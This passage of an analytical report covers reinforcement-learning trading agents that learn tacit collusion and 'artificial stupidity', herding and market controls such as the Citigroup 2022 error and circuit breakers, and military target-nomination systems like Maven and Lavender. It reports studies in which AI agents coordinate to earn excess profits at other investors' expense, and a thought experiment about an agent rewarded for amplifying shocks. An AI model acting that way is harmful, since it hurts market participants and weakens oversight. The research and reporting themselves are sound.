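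To test for a trigger, Dou and colleagues injected unexpected noise orders of different sizes into the trained market. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's average trade caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent each caused much the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period, which is what a threshold would produce. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' state, the index fell to zero.

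**Shared mistakes.** In noisy markets, or where there are few information-insensitive investors, the agents learned no such trigger but still earned excess profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". It arises because bad luck has a more lasting effect on the agents' estimates than good luck. Suppose, ignoring future profits, that a small order always earns 5, while a large one earns 6 on average but varies widely. With α at 0.15, one result of −4 lowers the agent's estimate for the large order from 6 to 4.5. The agent then switches to the small order, so the estimate stays uncorrected. One result of 16 would raise the estimate to 7.5, but the agent would keep placing large orders, and ordinary results would pull the estimate back towards 6. Because large orders are more exposed to luck, the agents abandon them too early and become too cautious. They all profit from this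 error because a cartel would also have every member trade cautiously.

The researchers also forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period in a noisy market. It made more money and its rival lost some. The rival did not react, so only the first agent's own faulty estimates had kept it from trading more aggressively.

Either way, the market is worse for other investors. In the invented example, competition brings the price to $104 and a cartel leaves it at $103, further from the true value of $106. In the simulations, prices were less accurate and liquidity was lower when the index was higher, so the market absorbed random orders less easily. Adding speculators, up to nine, generally weakened the effect. Regulators might remove the price triggers by limiting how much past information the agents can use, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could make the learning bias worse.

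In these experiments, all the speculators ran the same algorithm, mostly with the same settings. Dou and colleagues call this sameness "instrumental, though not necessary" and argue that it could arise in practice if firms build on similar underlying models.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Brown argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say did not exist. The objection has some force for the noisy markets, where each agent fails to take available profits. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior. Agents collude when they earn more than they would by competing and each could briefly gain at the others' expense. The choice of word matters more to a court than to a pension fund that gets a worse price.

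### Agents that plan ahead

The Q-learning agents above only react to their current state. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a newer study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which the agents also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later prices. The simulated market includes trend-followers, who buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling.

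Goldstein describes how, after good news, the agents buy together and push the price beyond what the news justifies. Trend-followers join in, and the agents then sell as the price falls back to the asset's real value. This is much harder to coordinate than simple restraint. Once a bubble is large, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the agents have little means of punishing a defector. When trend-following was strong, the agents still found workable price triggers without communicating.

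This behaviour also does more serious harm than restraint, because it creates the swings itself rather than making prices somewhat less accurate. But it depends on the market the researchers built, where the traders who would normally bet against a bubble have limited means to do so.

### Does anything deter cheating?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the 2020 price war but doubt that it was a punishment. They froze the tables of their 1,024 pairs of agents to stop further learning, then looked at how the agents behaved at prices other than their usual ones.

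They began by forcing one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut, although a cartel member has little reason to punish a price rise. They then traced where prices went from each of the 225 possible states. In 914 pairs, every state led back to the same resting point or cycle. Prices in those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after a price war is weak evidence of a scheme. Even with tables of random numbers, prices returned to their earlier values 70 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for trained tables.

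The agents also did badly against a rival that actually punished undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso programmed an opponent to charge a high price until an agent undercut it, and the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it.

The most important result is that agents could have profited from cheating if they had planned for the long run. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano's team would have predicted. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the partner's strategy fixed and calculated each agent's best long-run plan against it, that plan raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. They argue that prices stay high because both agents have stopped exploring and so never try these more profitable plans.

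The one-period test rules out only the crudest form of cheating, in which a firm undercuts once and then returns to its earlier strategy. The long-run calculation covers every possible plan, but only against a rival that never adapts. A live rival might learn to respond, so the 17.5 per cent figure is more useful as evidence that a deterrent is missing than as an estimate of what a cheating firm would earn. The gap was smaller, at 10.4 per cent, in five pairs that the researchers trained until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano's team had done.

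Finally, they paired each agent with one from a separate training run. An index based on prices instead of profits dropped from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano's team had seen a similar fall, from 0.85 to about 0.20, but they let the agents keep learning, and the new pairs recovered part of the loss over tens of thousands of periods. So the agents' collusion doesn't transfer to new partners, though they may learn to collude again if they stay together long enough.

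None of this directly refutes the price triggers in the trading simulation. Dou and colleagues found a threshold in their agents' reactions, and the excess profit vanished when the agents could no longer see the last price. This is good evidence that the profit depends on reacting to past prices, but weaker evidence that these reactions deter cheating. The check for profitable cheating covered only small departures from the learned strategy, and the 17.5 per cent gain came from much larger ones.

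### Poor exploration and better learners

Several researchers think high prices result mainly from poor experimentation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that even simple agents not designed to learn reward-and-retaliation strategies can fall into cycles of cooperation, because they learn at the same time and their errors become linked. The effect disappeared when the agents explored carefully or also estimated what they would have earned from actions they had not taken.

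*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reaches a similarly clear result for bandit algorithms, which learn the value of each action without tracking any state. Two identical learners that never randomise always arrive at high prices, but high prices never persist in the long run between learners from a broad class that keep some randomness, including agents that explore at a constant rate for ever. These results suggest that designers could avoid much of the problem. It is less clear that firms would want to, because random prices and trades cost them money, unlike high prices.

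More exploration alone may not be enough in a noisy market. Dou and colleagues let their agents try each action at random more than a million times on average, and the bias against large orders persisted. One reason is that a constant α gives older results less and less weight. At their setting of 0.01, the latest hundred or so results dominate an estimate, however many came before. A smaller α would reduce the effect of luck by averaging over more results, but it would make learning even slower.

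Modern systems usually replace the table with a neural network, so learning about one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained such agents and found that they could reach high prices within 50,000 periods instead of a million. The average index was lower, at about 0.3. Undercutting for one period failed to raise profit in only 36 per cent of tests, though in the rest it raised profit by at most 1 per cent. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, undercutting failed to raise profit in 41 per cent of tests, so such a failure is weak evidence of collusion on its own.

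*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) also found that deep-learning agents reach high prices without needing to communicate, in markets ranging from textbook demand to more varied consumer preferences. The agents in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* behaved more sensibly than those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined. They cut prices after a rival's cut and generally raised them after a rival's rise. The case against punishment as the explanation for high prices is therefore strong for agents that use small tables, but the question is still open for agents that use neural networks.

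### From petrol stations to share markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied as pricing software spread among them. Frick reports their main finding, that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the software but did not change significantly when only one station did. This suggests the software did more than predict demand better, since a lone adopter should have gained from that too.

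The margins rose gradually over about two years, which looks like learning but is much faster than the simulations would predict. The stations changed their prices about once an hour, and at that rate the million price changes in the simulations would take 114 years. Even Frick's faster agents would need nearly six years. The stations' software may have trained on past data, or it may have used a much simpler method. A program that matches any nearby price cut within the hour removes most of a rival's reason to cut, and it doesn't need to learn anything to do this. The study is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition, but it provides little evidence of how.

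The petrol station case carries over to securities only in part. A petrol station faces the same few rivals every day and can see their prices, while traders are mostly anonymous and new ones can enter as soon as profits look good. Learning through live trading would also take too long. Even at one second per period, the quickest sessions in the trading simulation would need more than three years of market hours, and the simulated agents have the advantage of learning the asset's true value at the end of each period.

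Dou and colleagues point out that trading firms avoid the delay by first training agents in simulated markets. But agents from different firms then meet without having trained together, and the pricing agents lost most of their coordination under that condition. An agent can learn excessive caution from noise alone, whichever agents it trained with, and carry it into any market. "Artificial stupidity" may therefore be the more likely problem in practice, though this is an inference because the trading simulations trained their agents together.

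Goldstein is more confident that results from the simulations will hold in real markets. He argues that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, whereas algorithms cannot tell the difference. That removes one objection to the simulations, but it doesn't show that real markets resemble the simulated one. The stranger test suggests that changing which other agents an algorithm trades with can matter a great deal.

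### What is known about live trading

Ordinary trading algorithms are widely used. Both retail and institutional investors use them to process information, assess opportunities and carry out trades, according to a 2020 SEC report cited in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025). It is much harder to say how many of these algorithms use reinforcement learning.

The clearest public case is an SEC-approved Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. An order type is a service for handling customers' orders, so its existence doesn't show that rival speculators are learning against one another. Dou's 2025 slides on the trading study also list cryptocurrency platforms and currency platforms such as MetaTrader. Dou and colleagues write that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI for trading, but they don't say which funds use learning agents or for what.

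Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, went further and said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Goldstein writes, researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. Without that data, a market full of colluding agents would be hard to tell from one in which people had become more cautious.

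## When many agents react at once, and how markets are stopped

Trading programs can act together without learning to cooperate. If several firms build their programs from similar models and data, one piece of news can make all of them sell, and the combined orders can move the price much further than the news justifies.

### How small sales add up

In a hypothetical market, ten funds each run a program that sells 8,000 shares for every dollar the price falls, which is a sensible way to limit losses. Every 100,000 shares sold push the price down by $1. Bad news then lowers the price by $2. If only one fund had such a program, it would sell 16,000 shares and push the price down by another 16 cents. That drop would trigger a little more selling, and the total fall would be about $2.17. With all ten programs running, the first round of selling is 160,000 shares, which lowers the price by a further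 $1.60. That triggers a second round of 128,000 shares, and the rounds continue until the price has fallen by a total of $10.

Each round is 0.8 times the size of the one before. In general, if *N* programs each sell *s* shares per dollar of decline, and each share sold lowers the price by *k* dollars, an initial shock of *d* dollars grows to

*d* / (1 − *Nsk*)

as long as *Nsk* is below 1. A firm that tests its own program sees only *sk*, which is 0.08 here, and would correctly conclude that the program is harmless by itself.

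*k* depends on who is willing to buy. Market makers, the firms that post standing offers to buy and sell, tend to cut back their offers when prices jump, because they may end up holding shares that keep falling. If they halve their offers, *k* doubles, *Nsk* rises to 1.6, and each round of selling is larger than the last. The price then falls until the funds run out of shares or someone new starts buying. Variety among the programs limits the fall. If five of the ten programs bought 8,000 shares for every dollar of decline, their orders would cancel out the other five's, and the fall would stop at the original $2.

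The danger therefore depends on how alike the programs are. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) argues that trading agents built on neural networks would probably become more alike over time. Hall was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. He reasons that investors move their money to whatever performs best. Once the industry has settled on the best design and every model can read all the available data, nobody has a financial reason to fund an alternative. Human traders can each process only some of the available information, which makes them individually worse at the job but leaves the market more varied and better able to absorb a surprise.

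Hall calls this an intuition, and he accepts that models with different data, settings and time horizons could prove as diverse as the people they replaced. His precedent is human behaviour in the 1990s, when the success of LTCM, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders, led banks and rival funds to hire mathematicians and pursue similar trades. Crises in Asia and Russia then almost destroyed LTCM, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

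He also imagines an agent that predicts other traders' orders instead of an asset's value. If it made its largest profits in disorderly markets, its training could reward it for amplifying a shock, and people might not notice until a real shock arrived. This is a thought experiment, and there is no example from a real market yet.

In laboratory versions of classic herding experiments, language models relied more on their own private information than human subjects do, which should mean fewer bubbles. But they could be led to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit, and a trading firm is likely to give them a similar instruction.

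### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Orders pass through the trading firm's own controls before they reach the exchange's. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, usually because the order is too large, its price is too far from the current one, or the program is sending too many messages. Traders cannot override a "hard" block, but they can dismiss the warning that a "soft" block displays.

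In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010) requires such checks of brokers that connect to an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. A broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The rule lets each broker set its own limits. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

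The EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more detailed. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They also need a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a named member of staff turns it back on. Such a throttle could have stopped the program that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital in 2012. Firms must also stress-test their systems at twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months, and their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem.

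Both sets of rules apply to each firm separately. In the invented market above, ten orders for 16,000 shares would pass every check, because each order is fine on its own.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, despite having hard blocks, soft blocks and two monitoring teams. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, later fined it and described the sequence of events in its *Final Notice* (2024). A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed the sum into the box for units. The system multiplied that number by the price of one unit, which must have been about $7,650, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

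| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248bn | $196bn |
| First checks in the algorithmic trading system | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions while the algorithm was selling | $163bn | about $26bn |
| Trader cancels the rest | about $25bn | $1.4bn, already sold |

Only 0.3 per cent of the basket was sold, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes an index of European shares was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup's staff asked colleagues and searched the newswires for the cause of the fall while their own algorithm was selling. The firm lost $48 million.

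The choice of algorithm limited the damage. It was a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which spreads an order over the day in line with trading volume to get close to that average price. Because it was set to finish by the close, it had sold little by 9:10, when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. An algorithm with a shorter deadline would have sold far more in that time.

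**Why the warnings failed.** The order set off 711 alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Of these alerts, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were warnings that the trader could dismiss. They all appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without scrolling down. A final window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

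A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order at once. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, but London did not. London limited each stock within a basket to $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million, but it did not block orders that were too large relative to the stock's usual daily volume. The firm had also loosened a control on live orders when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and never checked whether the new level still made sense.

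People were supposed to catch whatever the software let through. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was short-staffed because of planned leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the mistake, it handed the job to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. This team raised the matter by email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

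The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed an order through all of them. It had criticised the firm's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million for a single order. To get round this, staff split the order in two and sent the first part again, with no limit on the price. The matching order to sell did not reach the exchange in time, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million for the 2022 incident.

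### Loss limits and kill switches

Pre-trade checks on single orders can miss a program that sends thousands of small ones. Position limits cap how much a firm may hold, and loss limits cap how much it may lose. Both catch this problem by adding up what the program has already done. A firm's risk managers choose the limits, and software applies them. The software needs current data and the ability to block new orders. At Knight Capital, the relevant limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order.

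These limits can also contribute to the harm they are meant to prevent. The ten programs in the invented market were all following loss-limiting rules, and Hall lists similar stop-loss practices, along with similar models, among the causes of correlated selling. A limit that only prevents new purchases does not add to the selling, but it leaves the firm holding a position that may lose more. A limit that sells automatically protects the firm but harms the market if many other firms have chosen a similar level.

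A kill switch is blunter. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, on any or all exchanges. Usually a person decides when to do this, so the speed of the response depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and feels entitled to act. The switch cannot reverse completed trades. It also cancels the firm's offers to buy along with its offers to sell, which raises *k* in the earlier formula for everyone else. If several market makers use their switches in the same minute, the remaining sellers have fewer offers to buy from them.

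Even so, Hall thinks that any deep-learning trading agent must have internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, because no amount of training guarantees that it will behave predictably or adapt to a changed market. He thinks it is safer for firms to use deep learning to find trading signals and simpler programs to trade on them.

### Pauses for one share or the whole market

An exchange receives orders from every firm trading on it, so its controls are the first that can respond when many agents react at once. US exchanges use price bands for individual shares and a circuit breaker for the whole market. The SEC approved both in their present form in 2012, after the flash crash.

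The bands follow each share's average price over the previous five minutes. They are set 5 per cent above and below that average for most large companies, and wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. No trade can take place outside the bands. If the market stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share automatically stops for five minutes. No trading firm can trigger or veto the halt directly. Because the average moves with the price, the bands stop sudden drops but not steady ones. A share that lost 4 per cent every five minutes would stay within its band but be down almost 40 per cent after an hour.

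The market-wide circuit breaker covers slower declines. It stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. A 5 per cent fall does not trigger the circuit breaker, however sudden it is. Nor does the circuit breaker cover currencies, government bonds or cryptocurrencies, where the same programs may continue to trade. The EU has no equivalent that stops every exchange at once, and each exchange sets its own thresholds.

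The clearest evidence that trading halts work is the five-second pause on 6 May 2010, after which the price of the E-mini contract rose even though the fund's algorithm went on selling. A pause helps if buyers exist but need time to check that a low price is real. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the rise, because the price might have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it.

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. They didn't end the declines. On three of the four days the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 16 March it finished 12 per cent down, though it never reached the 13 per cent threshold. Nobody can know how the market would have moved on those days without the halts, so this is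 weak evidence both for and against them.

The main objection to halting trading is that a halt can cause the selling it is supposed to interrupt. If an index is down 6.5 per cent and trading stops at 7, anyone who has to sell today has a reason to do so in the next few minutes. Their sales push the index towards the threshold, which gives others the same reason. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this "magnet effect" formally in 1994. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the fourth day of the new system, the market fell to the second threshold within a couple of minutes of reopening from the first pause. The authorities suspended the breaker the next day.

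China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders returning from the pause knew they might have just moments to sell before trading halted again. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, which weakens the incentive to sell before a halt but doesn't remove it. Learning agents could strengthen that incentive, because an agent trained in a simulated market with halts might well discover that selling just before a halt is profitable.

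### What central banks expect from AI agents

Central bankers mostly describe herding by AI agents as something that could happen soon. In 2024, Hall said he was worried about possible future uses rather than anything he could see in the market. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, found in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

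Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar assessment in November 2026, saying that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags* (2026). He had raised the risk of herding in a February 2025 speech, covered in Treasury & Risk's *AI’s Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025), but by late 2026 he was more specific about the cause. He said that if traders rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, a shared flaw or a manipulated input could disrupt the market well beyond one firm.

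Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its stability report named AI as a significant risk. They were worried about cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a measure of concern about trading agents.

Barr also described how agents that manage people's savings could notice signs of strain at a bank and move deposits out within moments. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten funds, but bank withdrawals do not go through an exchange that can pause for 15 minutes.

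The Bank of England's position has moved further. A parliamentary committee accused it of waiting to see what happened, a charge Breeden (2026) rejected in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations of herding. In her speech that June, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that its existing rules were enough.

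The Citigroup case supports Breeden's doubts about human checks, because a trader saw the $196 billion total and approved it. But the same trader eventually realised the mistake and cancelled the order, after most of the automatic controls had let part of it through.

Breeden raised two possible remedies. The first is to write public policy aims into agents' objective functions, so that an agent would lose reward for destabilising the market. This would be difficult because, as the invented market shows, a single agent's contribution to a collapse is tiny and depends on what all the others do. The second is a market-wide equivalent of a kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Circuit breakers can already stop everyone from trading. Stopping only the faulty model would be less disruptive, but the authorities would need to know which orders came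 from it. European exchanges record which of a firm's algorithms sent an order, but each firm chooses its own codes, and the codes don't show whether forty firms have built on the same underlying model.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups. It links this mainly to cyber and operational risks. Its example of crowded trading is hedge funds, many of which borrow to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggested that some of these funds had helped push up French borrowing costs by cutting their positions, although the effects on other markets were limited. Borrowing makes such selling harder to avoid, because a fund that has to repay its lenders can't wait for a better price, whether a person or a program chose the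 trade.

*Project Logos* (2026) may provide direct evidence on herding among AI agents. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and they plan to compare the models' choices with those of simple rule-based programs under the same conditions. They want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, what happens under stress, and whether any intervention helps. The BIS lists the project as ongoing, with a proof-of-concept report planned. Because the project focuses on how agents divide their money between investments, it may provide more evidence on whether they end up holding the same assets than on what happens in the minutes after they all start to sell.

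## How military software nominates people and objects as targets

Software that nominates targets for attack is a decision-support system: it gives people information or recommendations but does not carry out the attack. Unlike a faulty trading program, which can lose millions before anyone notices, it harms nobody until an officer acts on its output. The danger depends on how many people and buildings it wrongly proposes and how many of those errors the officer catches.

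### From data to a strike

Press reports and official statements describe a similar sequence in the American and Israeli armed forces. Drones, satellites, radar and telephone networks supply the data. Software looks for objects in the images, or scores people by their records, and discards every result below a minimum score that someone has chosen. The remaining results are nominations, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. If the officer accepts, the military still has to locate the target, choose a weapon, estimate how many bystanders might die and carry out the strike.

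**Objects in images.** Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Its recognition models detect things such as vehicles and people in pictures and video. Such models usually learn from footage in which people have marked and named the objects. The military trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Given a new frame, a model draws a box around each thing it detects and attaches a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.82". The operator sees only detections that meet a chosen threshold, so this truck would be marked at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

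Google worked on Maven at first but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the models' detections with other data. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. People call both the models and the platform "Maven", but the two can fail in different ways. A model can mistake one object for another, while the platform can display an intelligence file that is years out of date.

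Lavender, an Israeli system, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. The book's examples of features that can raise a person's rating include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

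An officer of the same unit described a tool of this type in a 2023 lecture, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. It used positive-unlabelled learning. Its training data contained a list of people the army already regarded as militants and a much larger group the army had not classified. The program identified which features were more common on the list than off it, then scored everyone else by how closely they resembled the people on the list.

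A common version of the method relies on a simple equation. Let *s* be the probability that a person with certain features is on the list, *p* the probability that this person is a militant, and *c* the share of all militants whom the list already contains. If the list is a random sample of militants, then

*s* = *cp*

and dividing *s* by *c* gives the number the army wants. For example, if the list contains a tenth of all militants, and people with a certain pattern of calls have a 6 per cent chance of being on it, they have a 60 per cent chance of being militants.

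An army's list of known militants is unlikely to be a random sample of all militants. One of the officers told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives, whom it then used Lavender to find. The known militants may have had quite different habits from these junior operatives. The training data also contain no confirmed civilians, so a high scorer who isn't on the list may be an undiscovered militant or a mistake, and finding out which requires a separate investigation.

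**Buildings.** A third system, the Gospel, proposes structures to attack. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method as Lavender, although less is known about the Gospel. Its categories include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in press reports describe power targets as civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Finding such a building would count as a success for the software, so even perfect accuracy would not protect the people inside.

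| | Maven's recognition models | Lavender | The Gospel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images and video | Phone records, contacts, addresses | Surveillance data about places |
| Output | Detected objects | Rated individuals | Proposed structures |
| Possible mistake | Labelling a decoy as a tank | Giving a militant's relative a high rating | Listing a civilian building as a military one |

### Why a small error rate can produce a bad list

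In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are combatants. An army's software flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The resulting list has 36,700 people on it, 27,000 combatants and 9,700 civilians, so about 26 per cent are civilians.

The 9,700 are false positives, people the software flagged by mistake. The precision of the list, meaning the share of flagged people who really are combatants, is about 74 per cent. The list is so much worse than the 1 per cent error rate suggests because civilians outnumber combatants by 32 to 1. If *b* is the base rate (the combatants' share of the population), *d* the share of combatants that the software finds, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags,

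precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If only 3,000 of the million adults were combatants, *b* would be 0.003 and the same software's precision would fall to 21 per cent, so nearly four in five people on the list would be civilians.

Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together. A stricter threshold puts fewer civilians on the list but misses more combatants, and a looser one does the opposite. The table uses the original 30,000 combatants and invented error rates.

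| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 (60%) | 970 (0.1%) | 5% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 26% |
| Loose | 29,100 (97%) | 48,500 (5%) | 62.5% |

Each time the threshold is loosened, the people added are much more likely to be civilians than the average person on the list. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 17,730 people, about half of them civilians. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds another 40,900, of whom 95 per cent are civilians. If an army checked its list at the strict threshold and then loosened the threshold, it would be relying on a check that did not cover the people it had added.

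The choice of threshold depends on how many civilians an army is prepared to put on its list to find one more combatant. No calculation can identify the right threshold, so someone has to choose it, even if the software then applies it automatically.

### What is known about Lavender

Four of +972 Magazine's six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its use on a large scale. After that, the sources said, approving a name took seconds, and nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind it.

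If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would be misidentified as militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so a system could make that many mistakes even if it correctly cleared more than 99.8 per cent of those who were not militants.

The true number could have been higher. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that 37,000 was a peak that depended on where the army set the threshold. At times, a looser definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. A check on a sample from one threshold could not have measured the error rate at another. The wording of the check is also a problem, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter.

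A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples will tend to give high scores to other people who communicate like civil servants. The sources also said Lavender mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's old phone.

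Mistaken identity explains only some of the civilian deaths the officers described. They said the army often bombed marked men at home with their families, using a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that tracked phones and sent an alert when a man arrived. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. At 15 per strike, bombing 100 correctly identified men could kill 1,500 civilians without breaking the rule. The army made these choices about where and when to attack, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed them.

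The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify every target, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. The IDF also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

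The military's denial of any predictive AI is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions, which agrees with the military's statement. Anonymous officers and their own army disagree about whether analysts checked each name in late 2023. The officers had used the system themselves and broadly agreed with one another, so their account deserves considerable weight. But as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes, outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

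### How accurate and how fast Maven is

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent, according to Air Force Times. The earliest models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times under 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). All these figures are at least two years old, and the models in use now may be much better.

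A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. Overlooking a tank and labelling a tractor as a tank both lower the score, but only the second puts a farmer at risk. Without separate figures for misses and false alarms, the 60 per cent figure is not enough to work out how many wrong nominations reach an officer.

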